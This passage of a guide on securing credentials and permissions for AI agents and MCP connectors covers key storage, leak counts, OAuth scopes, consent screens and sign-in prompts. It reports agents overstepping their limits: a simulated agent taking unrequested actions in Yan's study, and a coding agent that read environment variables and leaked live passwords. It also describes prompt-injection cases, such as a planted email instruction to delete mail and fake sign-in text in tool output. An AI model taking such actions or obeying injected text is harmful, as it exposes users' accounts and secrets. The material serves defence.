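The server can then see who authorized the search, which agents passed it on and what limits each of them set. In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which covered six types. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four types but missed excessive hand-offs and hand-offs with no stated purpose. Those two break rules that AIP introduces, which ordinary tokens had no way to enforce. The checks added about 2.4 milliseconds to a task of 2.7 seconds, averaged over ten runs.

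AIP leaves some gaps. The final block is the agent's own report unless someone else checks and signs it. The token contains a spending limit but no running total, so other software has to stop an agent from spending the full budget more than once. A thief can replay a captured chain until it expires. AIP also helps only if both ends support it, and MCP's own authorization rules use OAuth.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which a person signs a statement of what one agent may do and secure hardware holds the agent's key. Nobody has fully built it yet. For now, an organisation can get part of the benefit by giving each agent its own credential, so that the log can at least be used to distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

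### A fixed key or a short-lived token

Elastic, which makes the search database Elasticsearch, documents both methods for the same MCP server. Its *Authenticate MCP clients with API keys* describes how a developer creates a key, sets its expiry date and permissions, and puts it in an environment variable. The sample key lasts 30 days. Elastic recommends key lifetimes of 1–7 days for development and 30–90 days for production.

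The first sample key can read every index, which is Elasticsearch's term for a collection of data. A second sample further down the page is limited to logs and metrics, but a developer in a hurry may well copy the first without reading that far.

Elastic's *Your AI agent doesn't need your API key* describes the OAuth method, which starts with a browser sign-in at the first tool call. The access token is short-lived, but the refresh token has a 30-day rolling expiry, so a connection in regular use doesn't need another sign-in. The log records the user, the client and the time of each approval, whereas with an API key it records only the key's name.

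Elastic overstates OAuth's advantage when it says a leaked key exposes everything its creator can access, while a leaked token exposes a single connection. Its own instructions show how to limit a key to a few indices, and its OAuth tokens carry the permissions of the user who approved them. For an agent that should have less access than its user, Elastic suggests signing in as a user with a narrower role or using a restricted key. It generally recommends OAuth when a person is using the agent, and keys for scheduled jobs where nobody can sign in.

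Many developers can't make this choice. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found that about 30% used OAuth, but they counted live remote servers. Open-source collections probably include many local servers, which don't use the OAuth flow.

### How long a thief can use each one

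Suppose a credential leaks and nobody notices.

| Leaked credential | When it leaks | How long the thief can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day API key | 5 days after its creation | 25 days, or 600 hours |
| One-hour access token | 20 minutes after its issue | 40 minutes |
| Refresh token with a 30-day rolling expiry | Any time before it expires | Indefinitely, if the thief uses it at least once every 30 days |

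The key is useful to the thief for 900 times as long as the access token. The refresh token is potentially worse than either. A thief who uses it every 29 days needs only twelve uses to keep it valid for more than a year, since the twelfth falls on day 348 and extends it to day 378.

That calculation holds only if the authorization server accepts the token from the thief's program and sets no overall time limit. Many servers issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If the thief uses the token first, the real client's next attempt to use it fails, and the server can treat that attempt as a sign of theft and end the connection.

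A short-lived token limits how long a thief has access only if the thief doesn't also get the refresh token, and clients often store the two together. Even without the refresh token, a stolen token that works for forty minutes gives a thief plenty of time to copy a small firm's customer list.

Keys without an expiry date can last for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) tested credentials from a snapshot of 224 million public code repositories. In July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and the median one had been public for 784 days. That median excludes revoked credentials, so it doesn't show how long a typical leak lasts. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, instead followed a fixed group of leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that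 more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026.

### Where to keep it

| Place | Who or what can read it |
| --- | --- |
| Chat | The model, the assistant's company, and anyone who can open the conversation or its logs |
| Configuration file | Programs that run under the user's account, often including the agent; sometimes other users of the computer; anyone with a backup or shared copy |
| Environment variable | The program that receives it, usually any program it starts, and the machine's administrators |
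| Secrets store | The store's administrators and every program with permission to fetch the secret |
| Separate service that adds the key to the request | The service and its administrators |

**Chat** is the worst place to put a credential. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes users typing credentials into the conversation for the model to pass to an MCP server, which leaves copies in the chat logs. Deleting the message may not delete those copies, so anyone who has done this should replace the credential.

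**A configuration file** keeps the key out of the conversation unless the agent opens the file. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's file on macOS had permissions that let any user of the computer read it, and Winterford and colleagues found the same permissions for the coding tools Cursor and VS Code. A parent folder with stricter permissions may keep other users out, but it won't stop malware running under the user's own account, and Winterford and colleagues name malware that searches the folders where these files are stored. A year later, Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools and reported that many still stored credentials as plain text in predictable places.

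**An environment variable** makes the configuration file safer to share, because the file contains only the variable's name. But the agent may still find the key. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding agent that couldn't find its configuration file, read the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords.

**A secrets store**, such as the macOS keychain, encrypts credentials and releases them to approved programs. The program that fetches a key still handles it as plain text, as a tool built with LangChain's stored connections does. If the program prints the key during debugging, the model may see it, because agent software feeds a program's output back to the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an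 agent, and found credential problems in 520. Such printing accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns.

**A separate service** can add the key after the model has decided to call a tool, as Anthropic's vault for Managed Agents does. Neither the model nor the tool's code needs to see the key. But the customer depends on the service's operator, and a breach there could expose many customers' keys at once.

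For the overnight reminders, Ngozi should use a separate service if her assistant offers one, and a secrets store if it doesn't. If the connector accepts only a configuration file, she should keep the file out of shared folders and set the key to expire soon.

### How many secrets leak through agents' files

The newest count, from November 2026, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a developer approves a command and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command in a settings file. Any password or key in the command can then become public when the developer publishes the project, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

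The security company Apiiro searched public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for such secrets and found 2,539 distinct ones in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). Current copies of the settings file held 1,379 of them, across 1,122 repositories (Maldonado, 2026, *Credenciales de Claude Code filtradas en 1.122 repos públicos*). The other 1,160 came from older versions of files, a settings file that teams share, and saved chat transcripts. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, but this is almost certainly the number of repositories, since only 1,379 added to the other 1,160 gives the total of 2,539.

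Lakera, another security company, measured how often a published settings file contains a secret, which Apiiro's total doesn't show. It checked about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that 428 of the packages included the settings file, and that 33 of those files, about one in 13, contained live credentials.

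In 2025, the latest year with a count, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked when it found them. It scanned new code as developers published it, using known key formats and machine learning to detect passwords and other secrets without a standard format. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides that have users paste keys into these files.

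Credentials also leak through instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to work on a project. The agent reads these files at the start of every session, so any key in them goes to the model. Radware's *The New .env* covered about 100,000 such files from GitHub. A broad pattern search flagged 24,441 of them, an AI model sorted the results, and researchers reviewed everything the model had marked as real. They found about 100 valuable credentials and 300 weaker ones, such as test passwords. Of the keys they could test safely, 60% still worked. People had typed in more than 80% of the leaked keys themselves.

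All of these counts come from companies that sell security products, and they cover only public files. Secrets may be more common in private files, since GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

### The September 2026 test of keeping keys away from the model

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a separate service that adds the key. They work for Corvic AI, and the service was their own company's product. They describe the threat in five stages:

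1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret in a chat message, a prompt, a source file or a connector's configuration.
2. **Propagation:** copies spread to the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection or an ordinary model error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the secret.
4. **Execution:** the secret's permissions allow someone to read, change or delete data.
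5. **Persistence:** a thief goes on using the secret outside the agent.

Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach can prevent the first two stages, but the last two need other safeguards as well.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. The first used a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The researchers searched the environment variables and 12 common file locations for credentials, and tried to reach two addresses where cloud machines can often collect them. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to two unrelated services. The second experiment used a GitHub connector. The researchers made a call that required authentication, inspected the request as the agent's code saw it, and again sent requests to echo services and an unrelated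 service.

All 16 security checks gave the expected result. GitHub accepted the call even though the agent's code supplied no key, and the researchers found no key in the variables, files, visible request or echoed replies.

However, the FRED connector didn't work, because the product was set up to send the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. This failure didn't affect the 16 out of 16 for security, which the researchers scored separately from whether connectors worked. But it does weaken the first experiment, because the echoed replies may have contained no key simply because the product never added one. The evidence that the key goes to the right place and nowhere else comes mainly from the GitHub run.

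The researchers call the study "purposive and small". They picked the checks deliberately and didn't repeat them to measure variation, so the result can't be used as a general success rate. They also didn't test redirects, OAuth token renewal, browser tools or an approved service that an attacker had taken over.

They then rated eight threats before and after adding the service, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5:

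| Threat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection in material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found where the agent's code runs | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

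These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. The risk from excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a key that can delete customer records can still delete them even if the agent never sees the key.

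## Judge the permissions a connector asks for

To reduce what a credential can do, someone has to grant fewer permissions, usually on a consent screen and often in a hurry.

### How a scope becomes a power over an account

Each scope covers a list of operations, such as "get message" or "delete event". When a program calls the service, the service checks the scopes on the program's token and carries out the call only if one of them covers it. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted 79 operations and 10 scopes for Gmail, and 37 operations and 17 scopes for Google Calendar.

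The user's own role also limits what a connector can access, as with Paddle's connector, so Ngozi grants much more access than a tuner does by approving the same consent screen.

A scope's name is only a rough guide to what it permits. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for reading public events covers more operations than its scope for reading events, although the name sounds narrower. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`, despite its name.

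Scopes are also easy to confuse with tools. A connector may offer the agent only "search mail" while its token also allows deleting mail. The agent can't delete anything through that connector, but the company holding the token could, and so could anyone who stole it.

### Read the consent screen line by line

Ngozi wants the assistant to summarise unread mail and propose meeting times. Suppose Martin gets a consent screen with these five lines:

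| Line on the screen | What it allows | Does the job need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read your email and settings | Reading every message in the mailbox, however old, with attachments | Yes |
| Manage drafts and send email | Writing to anyone from Martin's address | Only to save the proposed times as a draft reply |
| See when you are busy | The times of appointments, without titles or guests | Yes |
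| See, edit, share and delete all your calendars | Cancelling appointments, or showing a calendar to a stranger | No |
| Keep access to data you have shared | A refresh token, so that access continues after the first token expires | Not for a one-off summary |

Martin should first read the name of the company asking and check which of his accounts it wants. Whether the screen is genuine is a separate question. The most important parts of each line are the verbs and how much they cover. "Your email" means all of his email. The fourth line grants permission for all four of its verbs, even if the connector only ever uses "see".

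Permissions to send or delete deserve the most care, because Martin may not be able to undo the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

Some screens have a checkbox beside each permission. Martin can clear the boxes for any he doesn't need, and the likely downside is that some tool fails until he approves more. If there is only one button, he has to accept the whole list or do without the connector.

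### Count the permissions for the running case

If the firm's email provider were Google, the job would need two scopes. `gmail.readonly` covers the mail, and `calendar.freebusy` covers the busy times. "Allow all" would mean the full-mailbox scope and the full calendar scope. Both choices involve two scopes, but they allow very different numbers of operations:

| Operations that… | Two narrow scopes | "Allow all" |
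| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | 33 | 49 |
| Send | 0 | 2 |
| Change | 0 | 27 |
| Delete | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 33 | 90 |

The figures start from Zhu and colleagues' count of 32 operations under read-only Gmail access. The free/busy scope counts as one more. The other figures come from sorting Google's operations by what they do, with "move to trash" counted as deleting. The "send" figure is slightly too low because some calendar changes can also email invitations to guests.

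The count is a poor guide to how much harm each operation can do. One of the delete operations accepts a whole list of messages. The narrow set also gives more access than it appears to, because no Gmail scope covers only unread mail. An assistant that summarises this morning's messages could read ten years of them, including any password-reset links for other accounts.

Small changes to the job can change which scopes the connector needs. If the assistant must allow for a tuner's driving time between appointments, it needs to read the events themselves, including their addresses. If Martin wants the proposed times saved as a draft reply, the connector needs `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending, since Gmail has no scope for drafts alone. He may prefer to copy the times into a reply himself.

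### Why the first request is often too broad

If a server refuses a call without naming the scopes it needs, Claude requests every scope the server advertises. The Model Context Protocol sets this default for all clients. Anthropic says Claude also adds `offline_access`, which requests a refresh token, when the authorization server offers it.

According to the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol rules, general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a service to choose between its scopes, so they leave the decision to the authorization server and the user. This works well if the published list of scopes contains only what basic functions need, as the rules intend, but badly if a developer lists everything the server might ever use.

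Suppose Martin wants an agent to find an invoice in his email, and the mail server publishes four scopes, for reading, sending, deleting and changing settings. If the server names the reading scope when it refuses the first call, Martin sees a request for only that scope. Otherwise, he sees a request for all four, plus long-term access where it's available.

Developers also over-ask by choice. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set their tools needed. The figures are numbers of operations:

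| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only but requested permission to change and delete data. The extra access requested by Claude's Google Drive connector came from an optional scope. These findings date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its requests since.

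Apps were already requesting too much access before AI agents existed. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and judged that 50 requested more data than they needed. They had to infer each app's needs from its description, so some apps may have had reasons that the description left out.

### Start with little and ask again

Step-up authorization lets a connector start with one or two scopes and request more when a tool needs them. Suppose Martin's connector can only read at first, and he asks the assistant to email the proposed times to a customer. The server rejects the call with an error that lists the scope required for sending, and Martin sees a consent screen asking him to approve both reading and sending.

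He sees the request for permission to send mail when he wants to send something, so it's much easier to judge than one line in a long list on the first day. If he never sends mail through the assistant, the connector never gets that permission.

Requesting scopes one at a time adds consent screens. If a connector requests four scopes this way, each of the five people at Okafor Pianos could see four screens instead of one, or 20 across the firm instead of five. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should name all the scopes an operation needs in one refusal, so that a single tool call doesn't lead to several rounds of consent. In the draft internet standard *OAuth Scope Aggregation*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose that the agent work out the scopes for a whole multi-step job and request them together from each authorization server. Martin would again see a longer list, but he would know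 which job it was for.

WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that got stuck in an endless loop because it didn't keep its old scopes when it requested new ones. Such a client loses permission to read when it gains permission to send, fails the next time it has to read, and then trades send permission back for read permission. The July 2026 rules prevent this by making the client responsible for combining the old and new scopes.

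Anthropic warns that when a connector asks for more permissions in Claude, those granted in an earlier request "aren't reliably carried forward into the next one". If Martin approves sending on Monday and calendar changes on Tuesday, he may have to approve sending again on Wednesday. The connector's developer can avoid this by making each refusal for missing permissions list every permission the connector still needs, including those already granted.

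Asking in stages could also leave an agent with more access than planning ahead would, but this was rare in a test of Google's scopes. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight operations, each within one Google service. A program that took the narrowest permission at every step ended up with the smallest set for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. At least for Google's scopes, then, the main drawback of step-up is the prompts.

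### Where no scope is narrow enough

Google Drive shows how much a well-designed scope can help. Its full scope covers every file the user can open, including files that colleagues have shared. A narrower one, `drive.file`, covers only files that the app created or that the user opened with it or picked for it. If Martin picked only the price list, the assistant couldn't open the payroll. But it also couldn't find last spring's contract for him, because it can't search files he hasn't picked.

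Gmail has no equivalent. Xu counts 14 Gmail scopes, and none of them limits access to one sender or one day. Li and colleagues give the example of a travel feature in Uber that needs only flight confirmations but has to request access to all of the user's messages. Providers sometimes add narrower scopes, as Google did with free/busy access to calendars.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes can't solve the whole problem. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only offer permission to make transfers. A scope for transfers up to $500 would still let the agent send the wrong amount to the wrong person. Separate scopes for every payee and amount would be endless. If the job is to pay a quarter of the current balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance.

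Ngozi has the same difficulty with customer records, where she might want to allow "only this customer" or "only today". Limiting access to one customer would need a scope for every customer, and a refresh token can extend access well past today. According to Li and colleagues, most OAuth providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never end it.

She can instead limit what the account holds, by giving the assistant its own account at the email provider with one shared folder, one shared calendar and a rule that forwards booking enquiries to it. Even a scope for "all files" then covers only that folder. Similarly, one participant in Li and colleagues' survey would have let Uber see a separate folder of travel mail.

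OAuthHub, which Li and colleagues built, does this kind of filtering with software on the user's device. The software uses the broad permission to collect the data, then passes on only the part the app has declared it needs. The filtering added an average of 195 milliseconds per request on a PC. However, each app's developer has to support OAuthHub, and it can't serve an app that must respond while the user's devices are off.

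### Do people understand consent screens?

People seem to consider how much access an app requests, at least when a researcher asks them to read the request. Li and colleagues surveyed 100 people in the United States about requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability, a note-taking app. Between 91% and 97% understood that the ordinary request gave the app full access to the relevant data, and more than 40% said they would probably refuse it. When the researchers narrowed the request, refusals fell from 42.5% to 12.0% for Zoom, by 56% for Uber and by 78% for Notability.

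Participants were answering questions about hypothetical choices, and the researchers were studying their own system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to join a meeting in two minutes may read less carefully. An older study, *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information* (2023), found that many participants switched to a more private login method after seeing what each method shared.

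People who understand a request may still approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the decisions to a model, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

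The rules reduced the prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person but gave less protection. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the model did. People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they often agreed when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

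Nobody in the experiment could lose real money or mail, and the three designs differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a good reason to decide on dangerous permissions early. If Ngozi has the delete scope blocked for everyone, Martin can't approve it when he's tired.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) included walkthroughs of five commercial agents and found that their approaches to permissions varied widely, so experience with one assistant may not help much with the next.

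### Software that picks the smallest permissions

Several research systems are designed so that neither the user nor the model chooses the scopes. A review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), argues that researchers should judge such systems on false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as on the attacks they stop.

Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, works from each service's documentation, which lists the scopes that cover each operation. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope solves a small optimisation problem:

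minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation

Here x(s) is 1 if the system chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(s) is the number of operations the scope allows. The user then approves the chosen scopes once, for the session, or permanently. In one example, the user wants to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request full mailbox access, and the user has a chance to notice.

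The researchers tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, where it added 1–6% to the running time. Given the same job, three commercial language models found the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. Some of the other choices were too broad, and others were too narrow for the task to succeed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, without real participants, MiniScope's prompt rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. MiniScope can't stop misuse within a scope, so once Martin has allowed sending, a misled agent can write to anyone.

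Xu found that many tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, because two sets can each be enough for the task while each allows something the other doesn't. This happened for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own permission tables, so the rates could be different for real workloads.

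For example, a program can read project details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations | Operations that change something | Services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

MiniScope would presumably choose the first scope because its cost function counts operations, even though that scope allows more than twice as many changes as the second. A firm more worried about damage than snooping would want the second. Vendors' risk ratings don't always help. Microsoft gives the same privilege level to two permissions for one administrative task, though one allows 355 operations and the other 11.

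Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists of sufficient permission sets. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a set from which no permission could be dropped. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. In a separate test, models that saw only the permission names picked the option with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations, this rose to 79.9%. People might also benefit from seeing the number of operations, but consent screens rarely show it.

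PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, doesn't use scopes. Each service receives the user's request and works out which calls to expect, including the amounts and recipients. If the task is to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101. Services sign the values they return, so the agent can't invent a different balance.

PAuth stopped all 634 calls that strayed from the task. It also let through all 100 legitimate tasks, but only after the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without an extra prompt, which is probably closer to what users would experience, since people often give assistants vague instructions. The same researchers designed both the system and the test. PAuth would also require every participating service to run its own language model.

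A more modest system, ConLeash, reuses an approval only for calls that stay within set limits on the tool and its details. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested it with just 16 people.

### When a broad grant is reasonable

Broad permissions save people time. In the Gmail simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few prompts in three months. Too many prompts can also make people careless. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists both consent fatigue and excessive permissions as security threats.

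Narrow permissions can also make tasks fail, especially when nobody is there to approve more. If the overnight reminder job at Okafor Pianos lacks a scope it needs, it stops at 2 am and customers don't hear about their appointments. Ngozi should do a trial run during the day, then give the job every scope it needs before it runs overnight.

For the assistant that people use at their desks, the best compromise is probably a broad permission to read and a narrow one to write. Most requests involve looking something up, so a broad read permission removes most of the prompts. Sending and deleting are rarer, so asking separately for those adds few prompts. Reading can still do harm, so each person signs in separately to reach the customer records, which include notes about spare keys. Ngozi lets the assistant read all of Martin's mail and the firm's price lists, allows sending only for Martin,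 and doesn't allow deleting for anyone.

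## Answer a request for credentials

A credential prompt is any request that a user sign in, approve access, or enter a key, code or password so that an agent can continue. Ngozi can decide most permissions in advance, but these prompts appear while people are busy with something else. Martin may see several in a week, and his answers to some of them would go somewhere he doesn't expect.

### Six kinds of prompt

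| Prompt | What the user enters | Who receives it | Who gets access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent screen | A password, if not already signed in, then "Allow" | The service's authorization server | The program that made the request |
| Connect button in the conversation | Nothing in the chat, since the button opens a sign-in page | The connector's authorization server | The assistant |
| Settings form for a key | An API key, or a client ID and secret | The assistant's company, which sends an API key on to the connector with each call | With an API key, the assistant's company and the connector's operator |
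| Request in chat to paste a key or password | The secret itself | The model, the assistant's company and possibly the connector | Anyone who can read the conversation or its logs |
| Code to enter on another device | A short code, and perhaps a password | The service's real sign-in page | Whoever started the sign-in |
| Sign-in inside a browser the agent controls | A password | The website, and possibly the agent | The agent, for as long as the session lasts |

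With a consent screen or a device code, Martin can type his password into the email provider's own page and still give a stranger's program a token that grants access to his account. Checking that the page is genuine, the usual advice against phishing, doesn't protect him from this.

**Settings forms** in Claude may ask each person for an API key, which can open an account by itself, or for an OAuth client ID and secret, which aren't enough to open one. If a form asks for a client ID and secret, Anthropic requires it to link to a page where the connector's developer explains how to create them. Anthropic also tells developers never to accept a key as part of a web address, because addresses end up in server logs and browser histories. If a vendor tells Martin to paste in an address that ends with `?apiKey=` and his key, he should ask for another way to connect.

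Martin should refuse every request in chat for a key or password. The MCP rules give connectors other ways to get a secret, and pasting one into the chat leaves copies that he can't reliably delete.

**A browser that the agent controls** may let the agent read the page while Martin types. When a connector sends a user to a web page, the Model Context Protocol requires the client to open it where neither the client nor the model can inspect what the user enters. On an iPhone, for example, developers can use the SFSafariViewController component but not WKWebView. The requirement doesn't cover a browser that the agent operates as one of its tools. Martin should sign in through that kind of browser only if the product stops the agent from seeing the page while he types. Even then, the agent can use the account once he has signed in.

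### How a genuine prompt arises in Claude

Claude decides whether to open a sign-in based on the standard numeric status code in the server's reply, regardless of the reply's wording.

| The server's reply | What Claude does | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 401 | Pauses the call, runs the sign-in, then repeats the call | A Connect card, or nothing if the employer manages access |
| 403 with the error `insufficient_scope` | Asks for a new approval, then repeats the call | A request for more permissions |
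| Any other 403 | Stops | An error |
| 200, with "Please sign in" as the tool's result | Passes the text to the model | A sentence in the chat and no button |

When a reply with status code 200 contains "Please sign in", Claude treats the text as the tool's output, because the code means the request succeeded. Anthropic says Claude also ignores sign-in instructions in the header of a 200 reply.

The practical rule for users is therefore to sign in through the application's button and not to follow sign-in instructions in the model's text. Those instructions may come from the connector or from a prompt injection in an email, and Martin can't tell which by reading them. A link in the text can also be labeled "Connect".

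A "Please sign in" message in the chat is often a developer's mistake, so Martin needn't assume someone is attacking him. He can open the connector's page in the assistant's settings and connect from there. If that doesn't work, only the developer can fix it.

A Connect card doesn't prove that the connector is honest. Any server can reply with a 401, and the authorization server it names can be on a different host. Claude would show the same card for a dishonest connector. The card means that a connector in Martin's assistant has refused a call, and he still has to decide whether he trusts that connector.

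Genuine prompts can also appear unexpectedly. The Model Context Protocol requires a server to return a 401 for an expired token, so a connector that has worked for weeks may ask for a new sign-in if the client can't renew the token. A sign-in can also fail because the authorization server is slow. Claude waits up to 10 seconds for the server to exchange a code for a token, so Martin may have to sign in twice if it takes longer.

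### What a connector may ask for during a task

Some connectors need more than a sign-in to the connector itself. They may need a key for another service, or access to a mailbox at the email provider. MCP's feature for requesting something from the user during a task is called elicitation, and it has two forms.

In form mode, the assistant shows a small form and passes the answers to the server. The July 2026 rules forbid servers to use the form to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Servers can ask for a name, an email address or a username.

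Form fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. A text field can require an email address, a web address or a date, but there is no field type for a password. A server that broke the rule would therefore show an ordinary text box with a label such as "API key", and the client might not recognise it as a request for a secret. Martin should press "Decline" if he sees such a box.

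In URL mode, the server supplies a web address, and the user enters the secret or approves the access on that page. The client must:

- make clear which server is asking
- show the full address and its host, and get the user's consent before opening it
- not load the page in advance
- offer clear ways to decline or cancel

The client should also highlight the domain, the part of the address that somebody had to register. The address `mailco.example.check-login.example` belongs to whoever registered `check-login.example`, although it begins with another site's name. The client should warn about addresses with unusual characters, since some letters from other alphabets look just like Latin ones.

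The Model Context Protocol added URL mode because servers had no standard method and were using insecure ones, such as requesting API keys through forms. Clients don't have to support URL mode, and a server must not send a URL request to a client that doesn't. If Martin's assistant supports only forms, a connector that follows the protocol can't use elicitation to ask him for a key, so he would have to enter it somewhere else, such as the connector's own website.

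Martin can safely decline to open a page. The server must handle the refusal, and at worst the assistant can't finish the task. If he agrees, the client tells the server only that he agreed, and the client doesn't learn what he does on the page.

These rules can't stop a dishonest developer from writing a form that asks for a password. They help the user mainly by making such a form a clear violation. Other protocols may make the same expectation more common. Agent Client Protocol, another open standard for agents, has based its rules on the July 2026 version, including the requirement to show the host before opening a page.

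**Links meant for somebody else** are a risk even when the connector is legitimate. Suppose a stranger uses the same mail connector as Martin and persuades him to open a link that the connector created for the stranger. If the server doesn't check who opened the link, the stranger's session gets access to Martin's mailbox, even though every page Martin saw was genuine. The Model Context Protocol requires this check, which servers typically do with a session cookie. Martin can't see whether a server does the check, but he can avoid the problem by opening such links only from his own assistant.

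### How a real consent page can mislead

A consent page shows the name of the program requesting access. The authorization server may have received that name only from the program itself. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a malicious program that appears on the page as Claude Desktop, so that users approve it believing it is the real one.

The page may also leave out the return address, so the user can't see that the one-time code will go to an impostor. Here is how two requests to connect to the same connector might compare:

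| | Real assistant | Impostor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name on the page | Claude | Claude |
| Permission | Read your email | Read your email |
| Host of the return address | `claude.ai` | `calendar-help.example` |

Only the host name distinguishes them, so the Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to display the host name of the return address clearly. Anthropic also tells developers to identify a client whose ID is a web address by the host in that address, not by the name the client supplies.

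The correct host for the return address depends on who is requesting access. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps all return to `claude.ai`. When a separate company's connector asks for access to Martin's mailbox, the return address should use that company's host, not `claude.ai`.

Claude Code and many other programs that run on the user's computer use `localhost`, which means "this computer", as their return address. That host name is much less useful for identifying the client, because any program on the computer can listen there and claim to be the client. Model Context Protocol recommends a warning on the consent page if a client has only `localhost` return addresses.

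Impersonating a program through `localhost` takes more effort than through a web address, because the attacker must first get the user to run a malicious program, rather than just click a link and approve. For `localhost`, a Model Context Protocol proposal would have the company behind a client sign a short-lived statement confirming the client's identity. An impostor would then have to break into that company's systems or get past its sign-in. The longer-term idea is for the operating system to confirm the program's identity.

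Sometimes the user never sees the consent page. A connector's operator may use one client ID at the email provider for all its users and their assistants. If Martin has approved that ID before, the provider may skip its consent page. Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker's client can then get access through the connector without Martin's approval. To prevent this, the connector has to request the user's consent for each client separately before sending the user to the provider.

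### Why client registration is changing

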